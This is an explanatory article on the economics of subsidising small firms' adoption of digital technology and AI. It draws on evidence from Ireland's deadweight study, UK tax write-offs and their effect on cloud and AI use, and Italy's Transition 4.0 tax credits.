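# Can small business subsidies speed up the spread of AI?

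## How to tell whether a subsidy speeds up adoption

Many governments pay part of the cost when a small firm buys digital technology. Some issue vouchers, which entitle the firm to a fixed contribution toward the price of an approved product or service. Others use grants, tax credits or faster tax write-offs. Purchases have ranged from computers and accounting software to, more recently, tools built on artificial intelligence (AI). Most recipients are small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the European Union defines as having fewer than 250 employees. Micro firms usually have fewer than ten.

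The subsidy is meant to speed up diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Economists measure diffusion by how many firms use the technology and how intensively they use it. An official who runs a voucher scheme can easily count the firms that took the money, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what those firms would have done without the scheme. Firms also have little reason to reveal it, a problem that Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment discusses in *An Evaluation of Deadweight in the DETE Economic Appraisal Model (EAM)* (2026), drawing on earlier research on European regional aid.

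The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for assessing spending proposals, requires civil servants to set out what they expect to happen if current arrangements continue. They must then compare every other option with this counterfactual, called "business as usual". If a technology is already spreading, adoption would rise under business as usual too. Anyone who simply compares adoption before and after a scheme will therefore credit the scheme with growth that would have happened without it.

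### Why governments pay, and why a firm may be right to hold back

In *Incentivising Innovation and Adoption of ICT*, a report for the European Commission, Valbonesi and Biagi (2016) give five reasons why small firms may invest too little in information and communication technology. Much of the cost is fixed, however small the firm. Switching from one system to another can be expensive. Owners often know little about what the products do, and they cannot be sure the investment will pay off. Lenders are also reluctant to finance it.

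A lack of information is the easiest of these problems to see. *Understanding technology adoption among UK SMEs*, a study for the UK government, traced five stages by which small firms come to use basic productivity software and found gaps in what owners knew at each one. Finance is a separate problem, because a lender knows less than the owner about whether a new system will pay for itself, and software leaves little to repossess if it doesn't. A UK government review in 2025 listed financial constraints among the barriers inside firms. In *Main findings from the consultation process*, the OECD reports that its own fact-finding mission to the UK echoed many of that review's findings.

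When one firm adopts a technology, other firms can also benefit. Valbonesi and Biagi give the example of enterprise resource planning software, which ties together a firm's orders, stock and accounts. The software becomes more useful to each firm as more of its industry uses the same kind of system, because the systems can then work together. The first firm to buy pays the full cost but gets only part of that benefit. Know-how also spreads when staff change jobs or an owner sees a system working at a supplier's premises. A 2014 study for the UK business department identified these channels but found the size of the effect hard to quantify.

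Two of the five reasons for holding back, the lumpy cost and the uncertain payoff, may be good reasons not to buy. A four-person joinery with thirty orders a month has few sales over which to spread the cost of an order-management system, and may be right to keep its paper order book. Waiting can also make sense, since later versions are often cheaper and better. The Enterprise Research Centre's *Technology adoption and productivity*, on British small firms, starts from the premise that the productivity benefit may be large, limited or nil, depending on the technology and what the firm combines it with.

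A subsidy can increase adoption and still cost the economy more than it gains. If a voucher pays £1,000 towards a £2,000 product, a firm that expects £3,000 of benefit would buy it anyway, and a firm that expects £500 still wouldn't. The voucher changes the decision only for firms that expect between £1,000 and £2,000. If one of those firms expects £1,500 and is right, the economy has spent £2,000 to get £1,500, a loss of £500.

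So a scheme can change many firms' behaviour and still waste money. A subsidy is justified only if the firm underestimates the benefit, it cannot raise the cash for a purchase it knows is worthwhile, or more than £500 of benefit goes to other people. Advice might fix an information gap more cheaply than a voucher, and a loan might fix a shortage of cash. So it matters whether productivity rose among the firms that adopted AI because of the scheme, as well as how many there were.

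### A thousand vouchers

Suppose a government issues 1,000 of these £1,000 vouchers and firms use all of them. Without the vouchers, 600 of the firms would have bought the product at the same time, 300 would have bought it two years later, and 100 would not have bought it within five years.

Deadweight, the share of subsidised adoption or investment that would have happened anyway, is 60%, so £600,000 went to firms that did nothing differently. Additionality, the share that would not have happened without the subsidy, is 40%. The scheme cost £1 million and changed the behaviour of 400 firms, so each additional adopter cost £2,500, compared with £1,000 per subsidised firm.

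Most of that additionality is short-lived. The voucher only brought adoption forward for 300 of the 400 firms, which would have bought the product within two years anyway. After two years, the scheme has produced only 100 extra adopters, at £10,000 each. Both £2,500 and £10,000 are correct costs per extra adopter, but at different dates, so an additionality figure is hard to interpret without a date.

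One way round this is to count adopter-years, where one adopter-year is one firm using the product for one year.

| Firms | Without the voucher | Adopter-years gained over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Buy at the same time | 0 |
| 300 | Buy two years later | 600 |
| 100 | Do not buy within five years | 500 |
| 1,000 | | 1,100 |

The scheme's true gain is 1,100 adopter-years, a little over a fifth of the 5,000 you would get by simply counting 1,000 firms for five years. Even 1,100 is a generous estimate, because it assumes that every firm keeps using what it bought.

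Evaluators of tax credits for equipment have spending data more often than a list of adopters, so they tend to report an investment multiplier, which is the additional investment per euro (or pound) of public money. The 400 firms spent £800,000 that they would not otherwise have spent in the first two years, against £1 million of public money, so the multiplier is 0.8. Deadweight was 60%, not 20%, because 60% of the purchases would have happened anyway. The multiplier is higher than the 40% share of purchases that were additional because each additional buyer also put in £1,000 of its own.

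Take-up, the share of eligible firms that use a programme, limits how much the programme can speed up diffusion. Ignoring spillovers, the rise in the adoption rate among eligible firms is take-up multiplied by additionality. If 100,000 firms could have claimed one of the 1,000 vouchers, take-up is 1%, and the scheme lifts adoption by 0.4 percentage points for two years and by 0.1 points after that. Even if every voucher led to an adoption that would not otherwise have happened, the rise would be only one point. A small scheme can therefore be excellent value for money without noticeably speeding up the spread of a technology.

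Displacement affects the benefits more than the count of adopters. Say a café uses its voucher for an online ordering system and gains £10,000 in sales, of which £7,000 comes from the café next door. The economy is £3,000 better off, but an evaluator who compares the two cafés records an effect of £17,000, because one is up by £10,000 and the other is down by £7,000.

The share of firms using a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few firms adopt at first, when the product is expensive and unproven. Adoption speeds up as prices fall and owners hear from other users, then slows once most of the firms that stand to gain have bought. The curve levels off at a ceiling that may be well below 100%. Firms buy at different times because their circumstances differ. The UK government's *Factors influencing firms' adoption of advanced technologies* groups the influences into the technology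 itself, the organisation, and the business environment. A subsidy that only brings purchases forward shifts part of the curve to the left but leaves the ceiling unchanged, so after a few years the curves with and without the subsidy meet again. A subsidy that brings in firms that would never have bought raises the ceiling. If early recipients also teach neighbouring firms, the curve steepens for firms that received no subsidy, but this is the hardest of the three effects to measure.

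### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

The cheapest method is to ask recipients what they would have done without the money, but they are poor judges of how much it mattered. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals*, tested this with entrants in a business plan competition whose winners received US$50,000 on average. Because the competition was also an experiment, McKenzie could compare the entrants' answers with what happened to winners and losers. Winners overestimated how much the prize had raised their chances of running a business and how much it had helped the business grow. Their answers also didn't show which groups of entrants had gained most.

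It is harder to imagine having gone without a prize of that size than without a software voucher, and "would you have bought this anyway?" is an easier question than "how many staff would you have?". But recipients who overrate the help understate deadweight, which makes the subsidy look more effective than it was. If 200 of the 600 firms in the voucher example wrongly believe that the voucher made the difference, measured additionality rises from 40% to 60%, and the cost per additional adopter appears to fall from £2,500 to about £1,670. Some recipients may also bias their answers on purpose if they think the survey will affect future funding.

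Difference-in-differences estimates a subsidy's effect by measuring supported and unsupported firms before and after the scheme, then subtracting the change among unsupported firms from the change among supported ones. If use of a product rises from 20% to 70% among supported firms and from 20% to 40% among the rest, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups, such as better managers or a better location. Blomquist and Waldo used a version of it on Swedish fish farms and fish processors between 2007 and 2015. They put deadweight at about 35% in fish farming and 77% in processing, where the firms that responded were those with fewer than 20 employees. They attribute this to small firms finding it harder to borrow.

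The weakness is the assumption that adoption in both groups would have moved in parallel without the scheme. Firms tend to apply for investment support when they are about to invest, so adoption may already have been rising in the supported group. The S-curve adds to the problem, because an industry at 20% adoption may be entering its steep stretch while one at 60% is leaving it, and the two would then grow at different speeds even without a subsidy. Evaluators try to reduce the bias by pairing each recipient with an unsupported firm of similar size, sector and history, but they can match only on recorded data, which rarely include an owner's plans. Valbonesi and Biagi call finding a suitable control group probably the hardest part of evaluating a voucher scheme, and advise agencies to settle on one while designing the scheme.

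A subsidy with a sharp eligibility cut-off can supply its own control group. If only firms with fewer than 50 employees qualify, a firm with 49 and a firm with 51 are nearly the same, so the subsidy probably caused any jump in adoption at the cut-off. This method is called regression discontinuity, and Bronzini and Iachini applied it to research subsidies in Italy. It is more convincing than difference-in-differences because it only needs the two groups to be alike near the cut-off, not to share a trend over many years. Its main weakness is that it measures the effect only for firms near the cut-off. We can infer little from an effect at 50 employees about a firm with four, which is a serious gap because most small firms are very small. The method also needs many firms close to the cut-off, and it fails if firms can adjust their headcount to qualify.

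A randomised trial assigns support by chance. Suppose the government in the voucher example had 2,000 applicants, all like the original thousand, and drew 1,000 winners by lottery. After a year, all the winners have the product and so do 600 of the losers, so additionality is 40%. After three years, 900 of the losers have it and additionality is 10%. With a lottery, researchers don't have to guess what firms had planned or find similar firms to compare. But a team that stopped measuring at eighteen months would report 40% and miss the later fall to 10%.

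The main limit of a trial is that it covers only firms that applied, often few of them, and cannot show what would happen if a government offered the same support to a whole economy. The measured gap between firms that won the subsidy and firms that lost the draw widens if the winners take business from the losers, and narrows if the losers copy the winners. Agencies also dislike turning away eligible firms at random, which is one reason evaluators so often use the weaker methods.

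### What happened when Ireland tried to measure deadweight

The Irish study aimed to replace assumed deadweight figures with estimates. The department hired the consultancy ADAS to check the figures in the model that two state agencies use to appraise grants: Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish companies, and IDA Ireland, which attracts foreign ones.

ADAS surveyed recipients of environmental grants, asking whether their project would have gone ahead without the grant and, if so, whether at the same scale, at a smaller scale or later. These questions reflect a distinction that researchers on Irish industrial policy had already drawn between pure deadweight, where the identical project would have happened at the same time without the grant, and partial deadweight, where its size, timing or quality would have been different. ADAS then set rules for converting each answer into a deadweight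 percentage for the project, weighted by the size of the grant.

Converting a firm's survey answer into a deadweight estimate requires choosing a time horizon, which the survey cannot settle. If a firm truthfully says it would have bought two years later without the grant, then over a five-year horizon, three of its five years of use would have happened anyway, so the grant was 60% deadweight. Over a two-year horizon, the same grant had no deadweight.

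The survey gave some indication of how the grants had changed the timing, scale and specification of projects. But environmental grants are fairly new, and the sample was too small for precise estimates or for conclusions about grants in general. ADAS recommends against publishing survey estimates with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. With 150 recipients and an estimated share near one half, meeting that standard takes about 59 replies. Separate estimates for three equal-sized regions would take about 100 replies, or two thirds of all recipients. Small countries, and small schemes in large countries, quickly run out of recipients to survey.

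ADAS had far more data on general business grants and did not rely on recipients' opinions to assess them. It had an annual survey of around 4,600 firms, with records from 2010 to 2022. It first compared each firm's change after a grant with that firm's normal ups and downs, but gave up because sales and employment vary too much from year to year for a grant's effect to stand out. It then matched supported firms one to one with similar unsupported firms. Many firms lacked figures from before the grant, some had no close match, and many groups had too few pairs after ADAS split the sample by region, grant type and outcome.

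ADAS published no deadweight percentage for either kind of grant, and the earlier estimates it reviewed vary too widely to substitute for one. Tokila and Haapanen's estimates for Finnish business support run from 20% to over 70%, and Lenihan's for Irish schemes in 1999, based on questions to recipients, was about 78%. Because the programmes and methods differ so much, there is no standard figure that a government could apply to a software voucher.

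The recommendations mostly apply before grants are paid. Agencies should record each firm's size, sales and research spending when it applies, pool three to five years of grants, and keep track of applicants who narrowly missed out or will get support later, who make the best comparison group. Any survey should promise recipients that their answers will not affect future funding. Until better data are available, ADAS suggests a qualitative assessment for environmental grants, and the department's model keeps the deadweight levels it had before the study.

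## The United Kingdom's tax write-off for small firms' computers

The consultants in Ireland had too few recipients to survey and could not find enough similar firms that had received no support. A British tax break of the early 2000s happened to avoid both problems, because it was open to a great many firms and had a size limit. From 1 April 2000, a small firm could deduct the full cost of computers and software from its taxable profit in the year it bought them. The relief also covered cabling, internet-connected phones, set-top boxes and building a website. In its announcement, carried by Accountancy Age, the government said it wanted small businesses to "embrace e-commerce". The relief was due to end in March 2003, but the government extended it to 31 March 2004, the final date given in the *Capital Allowances Act 2001*.

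A firm counted as small if it met two of three tests: revenue of no more than £2.8 million, assets of no more than £1.4 million, and no more than 50 employees.

### What the write-off was worth

The relief was a tax deduction, which only reduces the profit on which a company pays tax. Small companies paid 20% in 2000, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament, so a company that deducted £10,000 saved £2,000. *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do* (Gaggl and Wright, 2017), the main study of the relief's effects, sometimes calls it a 100% tax credit, but a credit of that size would have covered the full cost of the computers.

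The firm would have saved the same £2,000 under the ordinary rules, but more slowly. Those rules let a small or medium-sized firm deduct 40% of the cost in the first year and 25% of whatever remained in each later year, according to a rate table in Accountancy Age's *Capital allowances*.

| Year | Tax saved under the ordinary allowance | Tax saved under the full write-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £800 | £2,000 |
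| 2 | £300 | £0 |
| 3 | £225 | £0 |
| Later years | £675 | £0 |
| Total | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The write-off let the company have £1,200 of its tax savings sooner. If it treated £107 next year as equal to £100 now (a discount rate of 7%), the ordinary savings had a present value of about £1,740. The write-off was therefore worth about £260 more, or 2.6% of the purchase price. An owner who was short of cash and discounted at 20% would have put the gain at about £530.

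The write-off was worth much less than a voucher that pays half the price. Because the company also pays tax on what the computers earn, the write-off lowered the benefit at which a £10,000 purchase breaks even from about £10,330 to £10,000. In theory, it should have changed the decision only for companies that expected a benefit in that range.

Some companies gained even less. The small companies' rate fell to 19% in 2002 (HMRC, *Corporation Tax*), which reduces the £260 to about £250. Companies with profits under £10,000 paid only 10% at first and nothing from 2002, according to HMRC, so a faster deduction could no longer reduce their tax.

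### Firms on either side of 50 employees

Gaggl and Wright used the size limit for a regression discontinuity. They treated 50 employees as the effective cut-off because, they say, very few firms with up to 50 staff exceeded the revenue or asset limits. Medium-sized firms kept the ordinary allowance, and no other tax relief at the time went only to small firms.

Many firms with just under 50 staff may not have qualified for the write-off. A firm with 50 staff stays under the revenue limit only if it takes in less than £56,000 per worker, and revenue per worker averaged about £110,000 among the surveyed firms with up to 50 staff. A few very high figures may have pulled up that average, and a firm over the revenue limit could still qualify on its assets. But if many firms just below 50 staff did not qualify, the jump at the cut-off understates the effect on those that did.

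No single source held everything the two economists needed, so they used four, which they could not link:

- the tax returns of all UK companies
- a quarterly survey of capital spending by 26,000 to 32,000 firms, which began in 2001
- the earnings and hours of 1% of UK employees, as their employers reported them
- the UK Innovation Survey of about 16,000 firms

Tax returns show that claims jumped at the 50-employee cut-off while the relief ran, but not in 2005 to 2007. Because a firm can claim for a computer it would have bought anyway, the spending survey is a better test of whether the relief raised spending. Between 2001 and 2004, firms just under the cut-off spent about £71,000 a year more on software, and £13,000 more on hardware, than firms just over it. Spending on buildings, vehicles and other equipment, which the relief did not cover, showed no jump. In a summary for economists,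 Gaggl and Wright (2015) put the increase at £1,684 per worker each year, about the price of an extra PC with business software.

These figures are averages over all eligible firms, whether or not they claimed, and nobody knows how many claimed. Gaggl and Wright found no sign that firms had kept their headcount down to qualify. Firms did not cluster just under 50 employees, and leaving out those with 48 to 50 made no real difference to the results. Public-sector employers, which could not use the relief, showed no jump at 50.

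Workers in firms just under the cut-off earned about £23 a week (around 7%) more than those in firms just over it, and worked almost an hour longer. Pay rose by about £42 a week for managers, professionals and technicians. Clerical and sales staff lost about £9 a week and half an hour of work, though the evidence for these losses is weak. Manual and service workers saw no clear change. The pattern suggests that the new systems helped people whose work involves judgement and took over some routine office work. The results don't show whether firms replaced their clerks or moved them into better jobs. The method also can't detect an effect on the number of staff, because that number decides which side of the cut-off a firm is on.

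Labour productivity, which the study measures as revenue per worker, was about £11,400 higher at firms under the cut-off, or roughly a tenth of the average. That is a very large return on £1,684 of computing. Some of the gain may come from reorganisation, since firms under the cut-off more often reported in the Innovation Survey that they had adopted advanced management techniques or changed their structure. Revenue is also a loose measure of output, because a firm that resells more bought-in goods raises its revenue per worker without producing more itself.

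None of the gains lasted. The gap in spending was widest at the start and had disappeared by 2005, and the gaps in pay, hours and productivity also closed. From 2005 to 2007, firms under the cut-off spent about £38,000 a year less on hardware and software than firms over it, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. If it is right, the lower spending offset about a third of the extra £340,000 these firms had spent over the previous four years, as you would expect if the relief had partly brought planned purchases forward.

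The loss of the productivity gain is harder to explain, because a computer bought in 2003 still works in 2005. Larger firms may have caught up, or small firms may have dropped the new ways of working. The Innovation Survey offers some support for the second explanation, but Gaggl and Wright call the loss "something of a mystery".

The study is good evidence that the relief changed what firms of around 50 people spent over three or four years, but much weaker evidence about the spread of computers. Its software comparison covers firms with roughly 13 to 87 employees and gives most weight to those near 50, which leaves out micro firms. The study also measures spending, not the number of users, so a company replacing all its PCs looks the same as one buying its first. It would overstate the national gain if firms under the cut-off hired their programmers away from firms just over it. The spending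 data start after the relief did, so nobody can check whether firms on either side of the cut-off spent similar amounts beforehand. The earnings data go back to 1997 and show no gap between them before the relief.

### Why so small a price cut moved so much money

A 2.6% price cut seems far too small to produce £84,000 of extra spending a year, and Gaggl and Wright also find this puzzling. They suggest that computers need less financial planning than larger investments and that managers in 2000 felt under pressure to buy them.

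Better evidence comes from the United States, where Congress twice introduced "bonus depreciation", which let firms deduct an extra share of the cost of new equipment immediately. Zwick and Mahon studied the policy in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), using the tax records of about 128,000 firms. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, such as telephone lines, with industries that buy short-lived equipment, such as computers. Firms normally spread the deductions for long-lived equipment over many years, so industries that buy it had more to gain from the bonus. The policy raised eligible investment by an estimated 10.4% from 2001 to 2004 and 16.9% from 2008 to 2010.

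Their example is a firm that buys $1 million of computers. A 50% bonus is worth $20,000 over the life of the equipment, or 2% of the price, which is close to the British figure, but it cuts the first year's tax bill by $140,000. Firms seem to have responded to the first-year saving. Those with taxable profit invested more, while those making a loss, which would have received the saving only in a later year, did not measurably respond. Firms with little cash in hand responded about two and a half times as strongly as firms with plenty.

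Firms also consider their current tax bill when they decide how much to buy. Another US rule let smaller investors deduct purchases in full up to an annual limit. Zwick and Mahon found that profitable firms' purchases clustered within $250 of the limit, and that the cluster moved whenever Congress raised it. Loss-making firms' purchases did not cluster there. Some of the clustering may come from how firms reported purchases rather than what they bought, but it shows that they wanted an immediate saving.

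Small firms tend to be short of cash, so they should react more, and in this study they did. The 30% of firms with the lowest sales responded about twice as strongly as the 30% with the highest. But the main sample leaves out firms whose eligible investment averaged $100,000 or less in the years they invested, and its median firm had sales of about $26 million. Eskandari (2023), by contrast, found that small firms' investment is less sensitive to a marginal tax cut than large firms' investment. The two results may be compatible, because a lower tax rate saves tax gradually as profits come in, whereas a write-off saves cash in the year of purchase.

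Judging by the US results, the British estimate is probably too big, even allowing for firms that care a lot about immediate cash. Zwick and Mahon measure the incentive by the present value of the deductions on each dollar spent, and a one-cent rise in that value goes with about 6% more investment by small firms. The British write-off raised it by 13 pence in the pound, which at a 20% tax rate is worth as much as 7.5 cents at the US rate of 35%. If British firms behaved like small American ones, they would have raised their spending by about 60%. For that increase to equal £84,000, a 50-person firm would have had to be spending about £140,000 a year already, or £2,800 per worker. That seems high for an ordinary firm, since £1,684 bought a PC with software.

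Unlike the British data, the American data show no clear slump after the bonus ended, so American firms may not have been simply bringing purchases forward.

### When the newer technology is rented

A strong response from small firms is good only if the government is paying for the right technology. In 2000 the right technology was easy to identify, because a firm that wanted computing power had to buy a computer. After Amazon launched its cloud service in 2006, firms could instead rent storage, processing and software over the internet.

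Britain introduced a tax relief called the Annual Investment Allowance in April 2008. It let firms of any size deduct the full cost of equipment, including IT and purchased software, up to a yearly ceiling. The ceiling started at £50,000, rose to £100,000, fell to £25,000, rose to £250,000 in January 2013 and reached £1 million in 2019. *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?* (DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues, 2024) uses these changes to study the effects on equipment spending and the use of cloud services.

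The researchers sorted firms by their average investment in 2005 and 2006, before anyone knew of the allowance, because firms might later adjust their spending to stay under the ceiling. A £50,000 ceiling gave no extra incentive to a firm that had averaged £75,000, since its next pound of investment would not qualify. When the ceiling rose to £100,000, that next pound qualified, and the firm moved into the treated group. The comparison group is firms that had always invested more than the ceiling.

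Treated firms raised their total investment by about 62% between 2007 and 2013, their hardware spending by 41% and their software spending by 28%. Spending on land and buildings, which the allowance did not cover, did not change. But by 2013 these firms were 16.5 percentage points less likely to use any cloud service. The gap was 37 points among firms with fewer than 50 employees and 14 points among larger ones.

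To see why an equipment allowance might do this, take a firm that can either buy a £10,000 server or rent the same storage for £2,500 a year. Rent is a running cost, so the firm always deducts it from profit in the year it pays. The allowance doesn't change that, but it brings forward the tax saving on the server, which may be enough to persuade a firm short of cash to buy. Once the firm owns the server, storing a few more files on it costs almost nothing, so the firm has a reason to put off renting for several more years.

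The effects on individual cloud services fit this account. Treated firms were 9 to 10 percentage points less likely to use the cloud for databases, file storage or customer records, all jobs that a firm's own server can do. The study found no significant effect on cloud email or office software, which do much less to replace a server.

DeStefano and colleagues also estimate that the allowance lowered cloud use across the UK by 7 to 9 percentage points, since a little under half of firms were in the treated group. Cloud use was growing by about 6 points a year, so the allowance delayed its spread by a little over a year. The estimate is rough because the survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees and the calculation leaves out knock-on effects between firms.

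The main weakness is the comparison between firms that had invested little in 2005 and 2006 and firms that had invested a lot. The team assumes that no firm used the cloud in 2007, so the cloud estimate depends only on the difference in cloud use between the two groups in 2013. The firms that had invested little used the cloud less, but they may be slow to adopt any new technology. Nobody can check whether the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, because cloud computing hardly existed then.

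The team responds by allowing for different trends among firms of different sizes, which cuts the effect from 16.5 points to 9, and in different industries, which cuts it to 12. The lack of a clear effect on email is also evidence against the idea that treated firms were just slow with everything. An effect of around 10 points seems easier to defend than 16.5. The result for small firms is less certain, since the typical firm in the sample had several hundred employees and the extra effect on firms with under 50 employees could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 43 points.

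American evidence partly counters this argument. Zwick and Mahon found that firms did not cut back on rented equipment when bonus depreciation made buying cheaper, and their rental payments grew slightly faster. But the rental figures combine buildings with equipment and end in 2010, when cloud services were still new.

### What the study says about AI

DeStefano and colleagues also examine two technologies that often run on rented computing, big data analytics and AI. Big data analytics is the analysis of large volumes of data from sources such as sensors, phones and social media. The survey defined AI as machine learning or natural language processing. Equipment allowances could in principle help with either, since a firm with more servers can process more data. But this kind of work needs computing in bursts, which suits renting because a hundred servers for one hour cost the same as one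 server for a hundred hours.

The allowance seems to have slowed the adoption of both big data analytics and AI. In 2019, treated firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to use big data analytics and 2.7 points less likely to use AI. The researchers estimate that AI use in the UK would have been 30% higher without the allowance, which delayed AI's spread by 1.2 years. Treated firms also paid their data analysts about 1.5% less than other firms, while the pay of other workers did not change, which fits with weaker demand for analysis.

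The AI figure is much less reliable than the cloud figure. Only 3.4% of the sampled firms, about 30, used AI in 2019. The estimated effect for firms with fewer than 50 employees is a drop of 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the share of all sampled firms that used AI. Also, 2019 was three years before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant building a model rather than paying for a subscription. The result supports the general claim that AI use depends on access to rented computing, but we can't use it to estimate how many months an equipment allowance would delay a small firm's use of a chatbot today.

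In a post for the World Bank, *Are Capital Incentives Slowing the Diffusion of Cloud, Big Data, and AI?*, the same researchers advise governments to adapt their incentives to services that firms rent. This is hard because a firm can already deduct the full cost of a cloud subscription in the year it pays. A 100% write-off for equipment therefore only gives buying the same tax treatment as renting. Tax rules in most rich countries still favour renting. The Tax Foundation (2026) estimates that firms in OECD countries recover on average 86% of the cost of machinery through deductions, after discounting later deductions to their present value.

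From April 2021 to March 2023, UK companies could deduct 130% of the cost of new equipment, according to HMRC's *Plant and Machinery Allowance (PMA)*. At the 19% tax rate then in force, £10,000 of servers saved a company £2,470 in tax, compared with £1,900 for £10,000 of cloud services. The 100% write-off that replaced this "super-deduction" removed the difference. A government that wanted to favour rented software would have to offer more than a full deduction, through a tax credit, a grant or a voucher. Any of these would cost the government the full amount, whereas a faster write-off mostly delays tax.

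## Italy's tax credits for digital machinery

Since 2017, Italy has let companies deduct more than the full cost of certain investments, mostly machinery rather than software. The aim was to spread "Industry 4.0", meaning production equipment that collects and exchanges data. A German government initiative popularised the term in 2011. Eligible goods include robots, 3D printers, warehouse systems and digitally controlled machine tools. A company could claim only once it had connected the machine to its own IT system, so that the two could exchange data and staff could load instructions remotely.

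### From a larger deduction to a credit

The first version of the subsidy, hyper-depreciation, ran from 2017 to 2019. A company that bought a €100,000 machine could deduct €250,000 from its taxable profit over the life of the machine. The extra €150,000 of deductions saved the company €36,000 in tax (Romano 2020, *Crescono gli occupati grazie agli investimenti agevolati in tecnologie 4.0*, a note for the employers' federation Confindustria). A company with no taxable profit got no immediate benefit.

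In 2020 the government replaced the deduction with a tax credit, as part of a package called Transition 4.0. A credit comes straight off what a company owes the tax authorities, so its value doesn't depend on how much profit the company makes. Companies received it in five yearly instalments at first and in three from 2021. The rates changed almost every year:

| Year of purchase | Machinery, first €2.5m | Machinery, €2.5m to €10m | Machinery, €10m to €20m | Software |
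|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| 2021 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 2022 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2023 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 2024 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 2025 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Hyper-depreciation was worth about €27,000 on a €100,000 machine, the 2020 credit about €35,000 and the 2021 credit about €47,000. These figures assume that the company would have written the machine off over ten years and discounts future savings at 7%. The British write-off was worth far less, about 2.6% of the price.

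Giunta and Mantuano (2025), in *Digital transition*, argue that constant changes to Italy's incentives weakened them. The changes also gave companies a reason to buy early. Parliament cut the rates for 2023 in the 2022 budget law, so companies had about a year's notice that the main rate would halve. Companies made about 60,000 subsidised purchases of machinery in 2022 and 27,000 in 2023. Some of the fall may be due to companies bringing purchases forward. But the 2023 figures are provisional, and a subsidy half the size would attract fewer buyers anyway.

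### Who claimed

The government's final evaluation is *Transition 4.0 Plan* (2026), by the Bank of Italy and the Ministry of Economy and Finance. Businesses earned about €35 billion in credits from 2020 to 2023. About €27 billion was for machinery, €4.5 billion for research and development, €2.6 billion for staff training and only €0.4 billion for software bought separately from a machine. The evaluation focuses on machinery bought by incorporated companies, which spent €60.2 billion on it and earned €21.8 billion in credits.

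*Gli incentivi in investimenti 4.0* (2024), the interim report by the same two institutions and the enterprise ministry, classifies companies by revenue rather than headcount. Micro firms have revenue of up to €2 million, small firms up to €10 million, and medium-sized firms up to €50 million. Anything above that is large.

In an average year, about 30% of large companies claimed the credits, compared with 13% of small companies and 2% of micro firms. The average claim was worth €573,000 to a large company and €48,000 to a micro firm. About three quarters of the micro firms that claimed did so in only one year, so their claims were mostly for single purchases.

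Over the four years, about 102,600 companies claimed the credit at least once. The evaluators' figures imply that roughly 11% of all Italian companies claimed it, including about 6% of micro firms. So the credit could have raised the share of companies with such machinery by at most about 11 percentage points.

About a quarter of the claimants had already used hyper-depreciation, and they earned more than half of the credits.

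### How the evaluators built a comparison group

Companies of any size could claim the credits, so Italy had no eligibility cut-off like the British limit of 50 employees. The evaluators instead used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the unsupported firms so that, as a group, they followed the same trend as the supported firms in the years before the subsidy.

Suppose claimants invested 4%, 5% and 6% of their assets in the three years before the credit. Among the companies that never claimed, a bakery invested 2% each year and a printer invested 3%, 5% and 7%. Neither company matches the claimants' trend on its own, but their average is 2.5%, 3.5% and 4.5%, always 1.5 points below the claimants. If the claimants invest 9% after the credit begins and the average is 5.5%, the gap has grown from 1.5 points to 3.5, so the estimated effect of the credit is 2 points.

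The evaluators did this separately for each combination of company size and year of first claim, which gave 16 groups. The method requires figures for every company in every year, so they left out companies without full accounts from 2016 to 2023. They also left out companies that had used hyper-depreciation, because they wanted to measure the effect of a first subsidised purchase.

Like the ordinary version, this method fails if something else changed at the claimants but not at the comparison companies around the time of the claim. The evaluators give the example of an unexpected jump in productivity, which might lead a company both to buy machines and to hire staff. The method would then attribute the whole change to the credit.

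A more basic problem is that the credit was free money for any company that bought an eligible machine, so the companies that didn't claim it are mostly companies that didn't buy. If 100 out of 1,000 companies were going to buy a new machine this year whatever the tax rules, all 100 would claim the credit. Their investment would jump and that of the other 900 wouldn't, so an evaluator would find a large effect even though the credit changed nothing. Matching the companies on data from earlier years doesn't solve this, because most of the 100 weren't buying machines then.

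The evaluators tested their results by allowing trends to differ by industry, age, size, revenue and past productivity. For micro firms that first claimed in 2020, the estimated effect stayed between 3.8 and 4 points in these tests, so a boom in one industry is unlikely to explain the result. But these controls don't account for why a particular company needed a machine in a particular year.

For the same micro firms, the gap shrank from 5.6 points in the first year to 3.7 in the second, 3.3 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. The gap lasted beyond the first year, which is some evidence that the credit mattered, because it should have closed after that year if the credit had only rewarded single purchases that would have happened anyway. But companies that were starting to expand for other reasons would also have kept investing more than the rest.

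### More machines, and a few more jobs

The investment rate, a company's investment in a year as a percentage of its assets the year before, rose in every size class, and by far the most among the smallest firms.

| Company size | Investment rate before the credit | Estimated rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 5.2% | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Small | 4.4% | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Medium | 3.9% | 0.7 |
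| Large | 3.4% | 0.4 |

The tax credits led micro firms to invest about 70% more than they otherwise would have, and large companies about 12% more. The evaluators attribute the difference to small firms' difficulty in borrowing and note that Zwick and Mahon found a similar pattern in the United States.

The evidence on jobs is weaker. The evaluators weighted companies to match on past investment, not past hiring, and in some groups the claimants' employment was already following a different trend from that of the comparison companies. They published no estimates for those groups. In the others, in the years where they found an effect, employment growth rose by 3 to 5 percentage points at micro firms and 2 to 3 at small ones. They found no effect at large companies.

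Across all claimants, the credit raised employment by an estimated 0.7% to 3.4%, at a cost of €109,000 to €270,000 per extra job. These ranges are wide because the evaluators had to guess the effect for groups where they could not estimate it. By 2023 the state had recovered 4% to 8% of the cost through the extra workers' income tax.

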